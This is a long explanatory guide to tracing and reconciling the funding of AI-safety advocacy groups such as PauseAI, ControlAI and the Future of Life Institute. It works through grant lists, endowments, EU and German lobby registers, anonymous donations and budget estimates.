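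The amounts on the site also mix money at different stages of being given. On 1 November 2026, the page of the Falcon Fund, one of Manifund's grant programmes, showed $272,000 contributed, while completed donations came to $163,000, to three projects. A fund's account on the site also doesn't show everything the fund gives. Manifund's Trace database estimates the 2026 giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at $25 million, about nine times the grants on the fund's Manifund account by 1 November. Trace has itemised only 9 per cent of the fund's lifetime giving, so most of that estimate is a lump sum that nobody can check against recipients.

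Other public lists have gaps that show up only when a funder also publishes a total. The database of EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds, lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million from its Long-Term Future Fund, while a chart from the same organisation shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. Both sources show 20 grants worth $1,156,340 for 2025, so most of the missing grants must be from other years. At the start of November 2026, BlueDot Impact reported 1,181 rapid grants, but readers could browse only 851 of them, worth $2.09 million out of about $3.5 million.

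Several large funders publish little or nothing. Longview Philanthropy has said that its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, without giving the sums. The Astralis Foundation's website has no totals, and the best figures for it come from an archived job advertisement. Advisers have some reason to withhold details, since the money belongs to their clients, who may want privacy, but a campaign could therefore receive a large gift through Longview without any public trace on the donor's side.

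Recipients sometimes announce grants that the funder has not yet published. Lightcone Commons had published no results from its first round by 1 November, but Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that day that the round's funders had decided to give it $275,000. A campaign's own announcements are therefore worth searching even when the funder has no list. Groups tend to announce good news, so their announcements are a poor basis for estimating a funder's total giving.

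### Before quoting a total

A few checks would change almost every part of the statement that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI safety $34 million in 2025.

The money is Tallinn's, but the payments may come from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, from another sponsor or from Survival and Flourishing Corp., so a search of tax returns for the fund's name could miss most of it. Searches for recipients need the same care because their names can change. The 2025 announcement lists $100,000 for the Open Memetics Institute, while the home page lists the same sum, through the same receiving charity, for Epistemic Garden.

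The fund announced the round in 2025, but matching deadlines ran until 30 September 2026, so some of the money would reach recipients' accounts a year later than the round's name suggests. For a multi-year grant from Coefficient, the difference can be several years.

The $34.33 million was the amount recommended, and $9.71 million of it was conditional. It would be accurate to say the donor "gave" only the part that had been paid.

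American lists use dollars, but many campaigns keep their accounts in pounds or euros. If the Dutch foundation received the $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global when a euro cost $1.10, it would record about €1,361,000. At $1.20 it would record about €1,248,000. A reader who converted at the wrong rate could mistake the €113,000 difference for a missing grant. A commitment that gives a range of years can create more uncertainty than the exchange rate. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to his foundation's AI safety fund over three to seven years, which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year.

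The 2025 round's total needs no correction for regrants, but a total for the whole field does. If funder A gives away $10 million, including $2 million to funder B, and B gives away $3 million, their lists add up to $13 million. Only $11 million reached organisations outside the pair, because A's $2 million appears in both lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 rows include $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has since put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Tallinn also funds Lightcone Commons directly, so some of his money may appear in three lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table also has two identical rows of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, a hardware researcher, which could be two payments or one entered twice.

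The journalist also has to remove grants for other causes, which leaves about $29 million for AI by one outside count. The journalist could more accurately write that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million of Tallinn's money in its 2025 round, mostly for AI safety, and that $9.71 million of this depended on what the recipients could raise elsewhere.

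## Reading what organisations publish about their own funders

Some recipients publish the names of their funders, which fills gaps in donors' grant lists. Most have no legal duty to do so, and what they publish ranges from full lists to almost nothing. A recipient's own list is most useful for gifts that leave little other public trace, such as those from individuals or from American charities to groups abroad.

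### From full lists to none

| What the group publishes | Example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Names and sums | PauseAI | Each named donor's share |
| Names and sums above a threshold | Epoch AI, from $70,000 | The shares of the large donors |
| Names without sums | FAR.AI, Centre for Future Generations | Who gives, but not who gives most |
| No full list | PauseAI UK | Little, apart from gifts through public platforms |

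Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and does not lobby, but its donor page is one of the more informative in the field. *Funders* gives the date and usually the purpose of each donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96 per cent, of the total of about $50.1 million listed. The page also names people who gave through donor-advised funds, such as Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000 this way in January 2025. The tax return of the fund's sponsor would not mention him.

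The effect of a disclosure threshold depends on the size of the group. A gift just under $70,000 would be less than 1 per cent of the roughly $10 million that Epoch lists for 2025. The same gift would cover about half of PauseAI UK's annual costs, so a small group that copied Epoch's threshold could leave its main backer off the list.

Donor lists also tend to leave out commercial income. Epoch separately lists organisations it has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. That list gives no amounts and may omit engagements under $30,000. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. A reader who looked only at donations would miss both connections to the industry.

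When a group names its funders without giving sums, one large donor can look like a broad coalition. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund, and describes them as a diverse group. Coefficient made FAR.AI a three-year grant of $28,675,000 in the same year. If FAR.AI counted the whole grant, Coefficient supplied up to 96 per cent of a total just above $30 million.

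The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that works on EU technology policy, gives more context but no sums either. Its *Funding principles* says that the Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation are covering its baseline costs for its first five years. CFG also discloses that Dreamery has backed pro-European and pro-climate political parties. Its list of programme supporters includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Giving What We Can USA, which both pass on other people's money, so the original donors remain unknown. CFG refers readers to an annual financial overview for more detail.

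### Dates that lie in the future

The largest entry on Epoch's page is $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving for general support, dated October 2026. A copy of the page saved on 28 April 2026 already included it, so the date cannot be when Epoch first learned of the grant or added the entry. Epoch does not explain its dates, but October was most likely when a promised grant, or an instalment of it, fell due.

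Someone who used the April copy to calculate Epoch's funding to date would have included $22.7 million that probably had not arrived. That entry was nearly half of the listed money Coefficient had given or promised Epoch. Without it, Coefficient's listed support for Epoch since 2022 comes to $25.1 million.

The date also makes it harder to compare Epoch's page with Coefficient's list, which gives the date Coefficient awarded each grant. The same grant could appear under early 2026 on Coefficient's list and under October on Epoch's page, so a reader who matched entries by month might count it as two grants. Matching by amount is safer, although a funder may list the full commitment while the recipient lists instalments.

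Epoch also does not say how long each grant lasts. Coefficient's general support was $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million in April 2025, and the increase could reflect rapid growth, a grant covering several years, or both. Dividing the $8.5 million by twelve to estimate a monthly budget would assume that the grant covers one year.

### PauseAI's donor page

In December 2025, PauseAI's donor page gave a total of €715,000, but the listed gifts add up to €718,177, which is €3,177 or 0.4 per cent more. Ordinary rounding would not produce €715,000, so PauseAI may have added a small gift without updating the total. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but checking the sum helps catch copying errors, which can be much larger.

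| Source of the listed gifts | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | €422,961 | 59% |
| Anonymous donors | About €50,000 | 7% |
| All other named donors | About €245,000 | 34% |

The Future of Life Institute therefore supplied more than half of the total, and many grantees set one half as the limit for any single source. Its share may have fallen since. If Tallinn and Moskovitz pay the $1,497,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for PauseAI Global in 2026, that money alone will exceed the December total.

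PauseAI gives no dates for most of the gifts, so readers cannot tell from the page how much the movement received in a particular year, and the €715,000 may not be one year's income. The missing dates also make it hard to match the gifts with donors' records. The institute's €422,961 is presumably a dollar grant converted into euros, since it equals about $500,000 at $1.18 to the euro, but it could also be the sum of several payments at different exchange rates.

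The page also gives no spending figures. PauseAI tells prospective donors that their money pays for small grants to community projects, volunteer stipends, local chapters, events, software and advertising, but not how much goes to each. A reader could not tell whether PauseAI had spent the €715,000 or still held most of it. The place to check is the Dutch foundation's first annual report.

The list also leaves out funding for the separate American group, PauseAI US. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a record of a grant to PauseAI US with a recommended amount of $200,000, which belongs in a different set of accounts. Money the British group raised itself is not listed either, but some of the listed money probably paid for British work, because PauseAI Global paid that group's costs until early 2026.

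PauseAI's page contains information that American tax returns may not. The Future of Life Institute does not have to name foreign recipients on its return, but PauseAI names the institute and gives the sum, so a reader can identify the grant.

### The Future of Life Institute's endowment

PauseAI's largest gift came from the Future of Life Institute, so identifying the original donors means tracing the institute's own money. The current version of the institute's *Finances* lists total spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. The institute says it did only limited fundraising that year and that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the difference between its income and spending.

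An endowment is money that an organisation invests and draws on over many years. In American usage, a fund "functioning as" an endowment is usually one that the board has chosen to treat this way, so the board can also decide to spend the capital. A group with such a fund can spend many times what it raises in a year. Its spending then depends mainly on the size of the fund, investment returns and the board's willingness to spend the capital.

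The fund goes back to Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, but the Future of Life Institute no longer holds most of the money. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show that net assets fell from $537.1 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million at the end, after the institute made $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on investments. The investment losses partly explain why the often-quoted value of the gift, $665.8 million, overstates what was available to spend.

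The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* give the figures for 2023 and 2024, and its *Financial Statements* give those for 2025.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $0.02m | $4.87m | $21.14m | $45.23m |
| Grants to others | $372.71m | $9.20m | $7.26m | $26.72m |
| All other spending | $6.33m | $7.12m | $10.14m | $19.47m |
| Total spending | $379.04m | $16.32m | $17.40m | $46.19m |
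| Net assets at year end | $11.58m | $1.21m | $5.09m | $4.28m |

Of the institute's 2025 contributions, $45,197,838 came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director. Other donors gave $36,821 in total, so this table alone could make the institute's fundraising look much more successful than it was. The foundation appears to hold the endowment and pass money to the institute as needed. The Lightcone Foundation is easy to confuse with Lightcone Infrastructure or Lightcone Commons.

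The Lightcone Foundation probably got much of its money from Buterin's gift through the institute, given the timing and the shared leadership, but the records do not show this directly. According to Siviq, the foundation reported revenue of $163.3 million in 2022, the year the institute gave away $372.7 million, and ended that year with $147.7 million. At least $209 million of the institute's 2022 grants must therefore have gone elsewhere. Lightcone's stated purpose is to support the Future of Life Foundation, another related body, mainly by making grants.

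ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists revenue of $21.3 million for 2024, while an older version of the institute's *Finances* page put that year's income from individual and new donors at $85,000. Both figures can be right, because $21.05 million of the revenue was donated investments, probably from the institute's endowment. Total revenue is therefore a poor measure of the institute's public support, and the $85,000 doesn't reflect its resources.

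The 2025 return will also make the institute look less secure than it probably is. Its net assets of $4.3 million would cover about five weeks of spending, but that calculation leaves out the Lightcone Foundation. Adding the two bodies' spending together, however, would count $45.2 million twice.

The endowment can run out. If the Lightcone Foundation supplied all the donated investments of 2023 and 2024, it gave the institute about $70.5 million over three years. If it had also earned nothing and made no other grants, it would have had about $77 million left, enough for less than two more years of giving at the 2025 rate. Investment returns could make the money last considerably longer, and other grants could use it up sooner. This balance is a guess, and the foundation's later tax returns would show the actual figure.

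### What the institute's grants add up to

The institute's total spending rose from about $17 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Grants rose almost fourfold to $26.7 million, while spending on everything else nearly doubled to $19.5 million. The $19.5 million covered the institute's own campaigns, staff, administration and outside contractors. Marketing and communications spending rose from $1.9 million to $5.8 million, more than the 2025 payroll of $5.0 million.

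The older web page listed grants as 49 per cent of 2024 spending, in figures marked approximate and unaudited. The audited figure of $7.26 million is 42 per cent. The two agree if the older page's figure includes $1.19 million of "contracts and awards", a type of payment that the newer page counts under professional fees. Comparing the percentages on the two pages would therefore understate the growth in grants.

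The Future of Life Institute publishes many of its grants, but not in one complete list. Its *2025 Grants* says it covers "some" of the institutional grants, and refers readers to separate pages for grants made through open calls for proposals. Manifund puts the institute's 2025 grants at $7.08 million, presumably based on what was public. That is about 26 per cent of the audited total, which leaves $19.6 million unexplained.

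Grants could be missing because the institute has not published them, because they appear on pages that Manifund did not count, or because the two sources use different dates. The institute records a grant as an expense when it makes an unconditional promise, which may be months before it posts the grant online. The 2025 tax return will settle the question only for American recipients. Until then, it would be wrong to say the institute gave $7 million in grants in 2025 or to assume that the other $19.6 million went to campaigns.

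The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It also refuses government money. Musk paid for the institute's first programme of academic grants, shortly after its founding in 2014, so the policy does not describe all of its past funding.

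The 2025 accounts allow a fairly strong test of the institute's policy on donations from AI companies, because all donors other than the Lightcone Foundation gave a total of only $36,821, and no AI company can have given more than that directly. The policy does not mention personal gifts from the companies' employees, which the Astralis Foundation, for example, also refuses. It also does not cover investments, and the institute's finance page does not list the endowment's holdings. If the endowment held AI shares, it would gain from the industry's growth without accepting donations from it.

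The institute says that Buterin has no role in its decisions, but Tallinn, another donor, is one of its five directors. The older finance page described Tallinn as an exception to the rule that donors do not influence the institute's positions. The newer page describes him as a director who follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. Either way, he can help choose the institute's policies by voting on the board.

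### The dispute over anonymous gifts

PauseAI UK has chosen to accept gifts from donors who do not want to be named publicly. Its director, Joseph Miller, would prefer to publish every donation, but says that much of the money now available to the group comes only on condition of anonymity. He also acknowledges that people may suspect a campaign with secret backers of serving those backers' interests.

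A funder could benefit from an advocacy group's work in several ways. An investor might want the group to target a competitor of a company they own shares in. Someone betting on a fall in AI shares could profit if a campaign for a pause succeeded, while someone who owned the shares might hope that warnings about powerful AI would attract buyers. An AI company could seek rules that burden its smaller rivals. A foreign government might want Britain to slow AI development while its own companies continue.

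Donors have legitimate reasons for anonymity. An employee of an AI company may fear retaliation at work. A donor who supports political candidates may worry that the industry's super PACs will attack them in response. Some donors fund policy groups that do not want to be associated with street protests. Others want to avoid fundraising calls.

PauseAI UK says it must know who its donors are even when the public does not. For donations above £1,000, it collects the donor's name, email address and country, and checks whether they are under sanctions, politically exposed or notorious. Above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI, not counting diversified holdings such as index funds. Collecting details on smaller gifts helps the group notice a donor who splits a large sum into many payments.

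The four-person board then decides whether to accept the gift. It can take money from someone with AI investments, but the gift must be unrestricted, and the group will return it if the donor tries to influence strategy. PauseAI UK applies similar rules to advisers who influence other people's donations, because they may have as much leverage as donors.

These rules address hidden influence better than public trust. A donor acting for a foreign government can lie on the form, and a small group has few ways to check. The board members are experienced PauseAI supporters, and only Miller has received pay from the movement. Their experience makes them likely to notice pressure to change the group's aims, but they also want the group to survive and may be reluctant to refuse a gift that would pay for new staff. Outsiders cannot see the donors' names, so they have to trust the board's judgment.

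Miller concedes that anonymity has two other drawbacks. Anonymous support can make a pause look like an extreme position that people are embarrassed to endorse, which is awkward for a movement that claims broad public backing. The group also has to keep quiet about who has refused to give, since observers could otherwise identify a donor by elimination.

It would be worse if the group did not know who its donors were. It could claim ignorance to deflect suspicion, and neither the public nor its board could check the claim. It might also accept money from someone under sanctions.

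Publishing anonymous gifts as a separate total, as PauseAI's international page does, would answer part of the objection to anonymity. Readers could then see that 7 per cent of the money, rather than 70 per cent, came from donors only the group could identify. PauseAI UK could also publish the size of its largest anonymous gift and say whether that donor has declared interests in AI. If there are few possible donors, these details might identify someone, but rounded ranges would reduce the risk. Anonymity is hardest to defend when one person provides most of the budget, because the public then has most reason to ask about influence.

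### What the EU register requires

Groups that lobby in Brussels face a partial disclosure rule. The European Parliament and the Commission created a joint register in 2011, and the Council joined as an observer in 2014 (Secretariat of the Transparency Register, 2025). The three institutions adopted the current rules in the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), which calls the register mandatory.

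In practice, lobbyists need to register for access such as meeting a European commissioner or obtaining a long-term pass to the Parliament. A group that only publishes reports or organises protests can stay off the register without breaking the law. The secretariat can investigate a registrant and remove it from the register, but cannot fine it.

The EU Transparency Register requires registrants that do not represent commercial interests to publish their total budget for the latest completed financial year and their main types of funding. They must also name any contributor that supplied more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of the budget, and state the amount. The German parliament's lobby register uses a very similar test. The threshold is €20,000 for a group with a budget of €200,000, but €3.9 million for one with a budget of €39 million. A donor could therefore give the Future of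 Life Institute €3 million without being named in either register.

LobbyFacts, which keeps dated copies of register entries, explains in *The Future Society* that registrants declaring themselves non-commercial have not had to give a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, declared no lobbying costs for 2023, but four of its people spent the equivalent of two full-time jobs on lobbying, and it had held seven high-level meetings with the Commission. "None declared" therefore does not mean that its lobbying cost nothing. Two full-time staff would probably cost well over €100,000 a year, an estimate that can be roughly checked against the older budgets on LobbyFacts.

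The Future of Life Institute's number in the EU Transparency Register is 787064543128-10, according to the *About us* page of the website it runs about the EU's AI Act. Its European priorities are the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons. For 2025, its entry has to name the Lightcone Foundation, which supplied nearly all the money, but does not have to name Buterin. The entry should show a budget of about €39 million. This covers all the institute's work, including grants around the world, so it would greatly overstate what the institute spends on lobbying in Brussels.

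The institute's entry in the German Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), reports donations of between €38.49 million and €38.50 million for 2025, including between €38.46 million and €38.47 million from the Lightcone Foundation. These amounts match the American accounts at about $1.175 to the euro. The institute declared zero lobbying expenditure and zero full-time equivalent lobbying staff in Germany, but named three people who lobby there, including its president, Max Tegmark. Occasional meetings could explain the zeros, but the zeros do not measure the institute's influence.

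Lobby registers can also provide accounts sooner than tax databases. The institute's auditors signed its 2025 accounts on 16 June 2026, and the German register had a copy by 30 June, more than four months before the extended deadline for the American tax return. The accounts list the Lightcone Foundation and the exact dollar amount it contributed, while the institute's finance page mentions only an endowment.

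## Comparing grants with budgets

A reader who has gathered a campaign's accounts, its funders' grant lists and its own statements can check them against one another. The grants rarely add up to what the campaign spends. They may come to less because some donors are on no public list, or to more because a funder announced three years of money at once. To find out which, it helps to put all the figures into one equation, for one organisation and one financial year:

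opening reserves + grants paid in the year + other income − spending = closing reserves

Any four of these figures are enough to calculate the fifth. Readers usually have only one or two reliable figures, so it helps to mark each of the five as known, estimated or missing.

| Figure | Known from | Estimated from |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reserves | Last year's balance sheet | The group's statement of how long its money would last |
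| Grants paid in the year | Funders' records of payments, or the group's own dated list | A commitment divided by the years it covers |
| Other income | A tax return or full accounts | Subtraction |
| Spending | A tax return or full accounts | A published budget, or the number of staff |
| Closing reserves | This year's balance sheet | The group's statement of how long its money will last |

Campaigns often publish their "runway", the time they can keep going on the money they have. A group that spends $25,000 a month and has four months of runway holds about $100,000.

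The marks matter most when a reader finds a figure by subtraction, because the result includes the errors in every figure used to calculate it. Suppose a campaign's tax return shows that it spent $500,000 and that its reserves rose by $50,000. Its income must have been $550,000. If the reader has found $400,000 of grants, $150,000 remains unexplained. If the $500,000 came instead from a budget that could be wrong by a fifth either way, the unexplained sum could be between $50,000 and $250,000.

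### PauseAI US

PauseAI US publishes its plans, so readers can estimate most of its figures. In a late-2024 appeal on Manifund, it budgeted $260,000 a year for the salaries of three full-time employees, $7,500 to $15,000 for events and about $24,000 for running costs such as bookkeeping, software and insurance. The total is $291,500 to $299,000 a year. The group asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025, about half the annual total, so the request is consistent with the budget.

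PauseAI US made the appeal because it had received less income than it expected and would run out of money at the end of 2024. It had received advance grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund but nothing in the main round. The appeal raised $100,000. One donor, Greg Colbourn, wrote on the project page that he gave one bitcoin. Bitcoin traded between just under $70,000 and just over $100,000 in the last two months of 2024, so he probably gave most of the total.

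The group's 2024 revenue of $288,000 and expenses of $249,000 come from its tax return, as reported by a directory. Its 2025 column is based on *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, in which its director, Holly Elmore, projected a 2026 budget of $440,000 and said this was in line with the previous year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reserves | About $0 (estimated) | $39,000 (estimated) |
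| Grants found | $100,000 from Manifund (known) | $0 to $200,000 (estimated) |
| Other income | $188,000 (by subtraction) | At least $201,000 to $401,000 (by subtraction) |
| Spending | $249,000 (known) | $440,000 (estimated) |
| Closing reserves | $39,000 (estimated) | Missing, assumed to be at least $0 |

The opening figure for 2024 is close to zero because the corporation was formed that January. The 2025 grants are given as a range because PauseAI US could have received a recommended $200,000 grant in 2025, in 2026 or partly in each. The Future of Life Institute published its record of that grant in May 2026.

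PauseAI US's closing figure for 2024 does not fit its appeal very well. If its money was due to run out in December and it then raised $100,000 for the next year, it should have ended 2024 with about $100,000, but the tax figures imply only $39,000. The group may have spent more in the last months of the year than it had planned. Or it may have treated the $100,000 as 2025 income, in which case the $39,000 was a separate reserve, worth about seven weeks of spending. That would move $100,000 from the 2024 column to the 2025 column and reduce the unexplained income in 2025 to between $101,000 and $301,000. The balance sheet in the 2024 return would probably show which explanation is right.

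Even the smallest of these sums is a large part of a $440,000 budget. Some of it may well have come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a comment under her post, Elmore named that fund and the Future of Life Institute among the group's "many funders". The rest may be gifts from individuals, which the group collects through online donation services. Elmore has been the group's only fundraiser, and she considers its income more diverse than that of most effective altruism charities.

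Statements about funders need dates as much as the figures do. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, an earlier appeal to users of an online forum, PauseAI US told readers that it had "no big funders" and depended on people like them. That was probably accurate when one or two individuals were keeping the group open, but it was no longer true after the institute's grant.

In late 2024 the group had expected to need about $440,000 less a third, so the current figure is about 50 per cent higher, although it still had three staff. Higher pay, lobbying or events could explain the increase, but Elmore gives no breakdown. Her fundraising goal for 2026 was $1 million, to build up reserves and to hire. That would cover 27 months at the projected rate of spending, so reporting the goal as the group's budget would make the budget look more than twice as large as it is.

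The 2025 tax return for PauseAI US will replace most of the estimates. Readers can look for it under the taxpayer number the group gives, 99-0899650, which is safer than searching by name because several organisations are called PauseAI.

### Estimating ControlAI's budget

ControlAI publishes much less, and its British filings have not been established, so the table cannot yet include figures from its accounts. Its spending has to be estimated from its staff and advertising. The best account of its size comes from lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI's work in the British parliament with eight other campaigns. They put its team at 9 to 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026, with about three working on the British parliament and slightly more than one on the US Congress.

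The two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They disclose this and say that ControlAI commented on their draft and supplied some of the data. Andrea Miotti and two colleagues at ControlAI give a similar figure, fewer than 15 people in 2025, in an account of the organisation's plans, but both figures probably come from ControlAI.

The cost of each employee has to be assumed. A low figure is $80,000 a year (about £60,000) including employer's taxes and pension, which would be modest for a London policy group. A high figure is $180,000, since ControlAI also has staff in Washington, where pay is higher. ControlAI says that with a budget of $50 million a year, it would pay its public awareness team $100,000 to $200,000 each. It calls this only a slight improvement in pay, which suggests that current salaries are not much lower. Nine people at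 the low rate cost $720,000, and fifteen at the high rate cost $2.7 million.

Advertising spending is harder to estimate. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, puts the current American audience for ControlAI's messages at about 200 million views, presumably per year. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The total includes both paid and unpaid views. The paper puts the average price of YouTube advertising at about $9 per thousand views, with a range from $3 to $23. At the average price, ControlAI would have spent $1.8 million if it had paid for every view, or $900,000 if it had paid for half of them.

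Another calculation gives a smaller figure for ControlAI's current advertising spending, about $500,000. With a $50 million budget, ControlAI would spend $16 million on advertising and expects about 2 billion American views, ten times its current number. Advertising usually becomes less efficient as it grows, and Miotti and colleagues think it likely that 30 times the spending would bring only 10 to 15 times the views. Dividing the $16 million by 30 gives the $500,000 estimate. But Miotti's team offered that ratio for growth beyond the $50 million level, so applying it to a small campaign is a guess.

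| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9 at $80,000: $0.72m | 12 at $120,000: $1.44m | 15 at $180,000: $2.70m |
| Advertising | $0.50m | $0.90m | $1.80m |
| Rent, travel, lawyers and other costs, at 20, 25 and 30 per cent of staff costs | $0.14m | $0.36m | $0.81m |
| Total for a year | $1.4m | $2.7m | $5.3m |

The estimate is therefore roughly $1.4 million to $5.3 million a year for 2025 and early 2026. The real figure could lie outside this range. If ControlAI had paid for all its American views at the highest price, $23 per thousand, the high total would rise to about $8 million. The table also has no separate line for payments to online video makers, although ControlAI counts 14 collaborations with them, some paid. ControlAI's spending has probably grown since, because its *2025 Impact report* set out plans to expand in the United States and open in every other G7 country.

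A small part of the estimate can be checked against the German lobby register, where ControlAI's American entity declared donations of about $130,000 to $140,000 for February to December 2025. That would pay for one employee in Washington and a little more, close to the staffing that lgonza and the co-author describe, but not for even $500,000 of American advertising. If ControlAI spent that much in 2025, its British company must have bought most of the advertisements.

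There is almost no grant data for this comparison. Miotti and colleagues name no donors in their appeal, and the British company's gift to the American entity is only a transfer within the campaign. Finding outside grants means searching each funder's list for both "ControlAI" and "Secure Future Research", the British company's registered name. Many gifts may not be listed anywhere, because individuals do not report their giving in public.

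In its appeal, ControlAI asks individuals to get in touch if they are considering giving $100,000 or more, and it is not set up to take smaller gifts. If it had followed the same policy throughout the year, an income of $2.7 million would have come from at most 27 donors. The donors missing from the record are therefore probably few and rich.

The lack of a budget also weakens claims about value for money. By May 2026 ControlAI had persuaded 125 British parliamentarians and members of devolved legislatures to sign its statement, in 16 months. lgonza and the co-author conclude that more funding for its work with lawmakers is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but they measure its resources in staff rather than money. Three people at $120,000 a year each cost $480,000 over 16 months, or about $3,800 per signature. The middle estimate for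 the whole organisation over that period is $3.6 million, or nearly $29,000 per signature. The true cost is between the two, because ControlAI was also working in other countries and advertising to the public, and some of that work may have helped in Britain.

### The appeal for $50 million a year

In April 2026 ControlAI said it would need about $50 million a year for a real chance of winning an international ban on superintelligent AI. This is a funding goal, not its current budget, and on the estimates above it is between 9 and 36 times what ControlAI was spending.

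The $50 million is approximate; a footnote gives a range of $30 million to $80 million. The money would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, about six to work with state legislatures and about six to run advertising. ControlAI would also more than triple its work in Britain and do as much in each of the other G7 countries as it does in Britain now. The $16 million for advertising seems to cover only the United States, which would get 60 per cent of the total. If so, advertising would take about $27 million, more than half the budget.

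Miotti and colleagues estimate about a 10 per cent chance of success with $50 million a year and about 30 per cent with $500 million. They acknowledge that these probabilities are mostly gut feeling, reached after considering obstacles such as keeping a good internal culture during rapid growth and getting major powers to take part. Some readers objected that a fundraising appeal should not lead with a forecast based on so little evidence. One of the three writers replied that any forecast about public opinion ultimately rests on guesswork. The cost estimates are better supported than the probabilities, because ControlAI can price staff and advertising. A donor could accept the cost estimates and still think success much less likely.

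### What causes a gap, and how to recognise it

Six causes explain most differences between the grants a reader finds and what a campaign spends, and more than one may apply in the same year.

| Cause | What the reader sees | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted donors | Grants fall short of spending year after year | Public appeals, donors' comments, large unnamed gifts on a tax return |
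| Multi-year grants | Grants exceed spending in the first year and fall short later | A term of several years in the funder's entry; a jump in income or deferred income |
| Unpaid pledges | Grants exceed income | Wording such as "up to" or "matching"; a deadline for raising other money |
| A different entity | One body's grants exceed its income, or its spending has no visible source | The payee's legal name; transfers to or from a sister body |
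| Differing financial years | A shortfall in one year and a similar excess in the next | Different year ends; a gap that closes when the reader adds the years together |
| Regrants | One sum appears twice, or a small percentage is missing | A grantmaker or fiscal sponsor among the donors |

Donors can be missing from grant lists even when a large funder arranged the gift. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving explains that its work in this field typically involves advising other donors on their own giving instead of pooling money in one fund. A campaign could receive a large sum on Coefficient's advice, and Coefficient would have no reason to include it in its grant list.

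Appeals with matching pledges are easy to mistake for completed gifts. In December 2025 PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 for volunteer stipends, exactly enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year. Donors had promised to match contributions until Christmas, but PauseAI did not specify whether the matching money would count towards the €21,000 or be added to it. If matching was euro for euro, the public had to give €10,500 if the matching money counted towards the target, while a fully matched appeal could bring in €42,000 if it did not. Because the €21,000 was a target, a reader would need to find out how much PauseAI received before counting it as income.

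Some of the largest gaps between grants and budgets arise among groups with similar names. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how PauseAI Global paid PauseAI UK's early costs, so no grants to the UK group match that spending. By September 2026 PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had fallen out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, which sides with PauseAI Global. The two now seem unlikely to share costs, so it is more important to check which of them received a grant.

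A fiscal sponsor's fee creates a small difference between what donors give and what a group receives, which can look like an error. While Manifund sponsored PauseAI US, it kept 5 per cent of every donation to the group, including donations that did not come through its site. If donors gave $100,000, PauseAI US would have received $95,000. Other projects on Manifund paid no fee at the time, so the deduction does not apply to every grant there.

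Two discrepancies can also cancel out. Suppose a campaign spends $500,000 and the reader finds exactly $500,000 of grants. One grant may be a $200,000 pledge that the funder never paid, while an unlisted donor gave $200,000. The totals would match, but the reader would attribute two-fifths of the campaign's funding to the wrong source. Matching totals are therefore more convincing if the reader has matched each grant to a payment.

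### What a gap does not prove

The size of an unexplained sum can't show that a campaign is hiding an embarrassing backer, though people sometimes cite it as evidence. The $201,000 at the low end of PauseAI US's unexplained 2025 income could have come from one AI investor or from 4,020 people who gave $50 each. Evidence for a hidden backer would have to come from elsewhere, such as a single large unnamed gift on the tax return, a change in the campaign's aims after new money arrived, or a document that names the donor.

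A missing grant also does not show what a funder thought of a campaign. Elmore claims that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that its real motive was to protect Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so the conflict of interest she points to was real. But she offers no document to support her account of the motive, and, as a commenter on her post noted, a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a judgement that the group fell just short of the standard for funding. Three years later the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $480,000 of Moskovitz's money for PauseAI Global. That is a different organisation from Elmore's, and the views of Moskovitz or his advisers may have changed, but the recommendation is hard to reconcile with a lasting objection to campaigns for a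 pause.

Grantmakers also turn down groups they like, because they lack money or time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) describes three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 many good organisations were growing beyond the fund's ability to support them. He also warns that recommenders don't have time to investigate every promising application seriously and must rely on rules of thumb.

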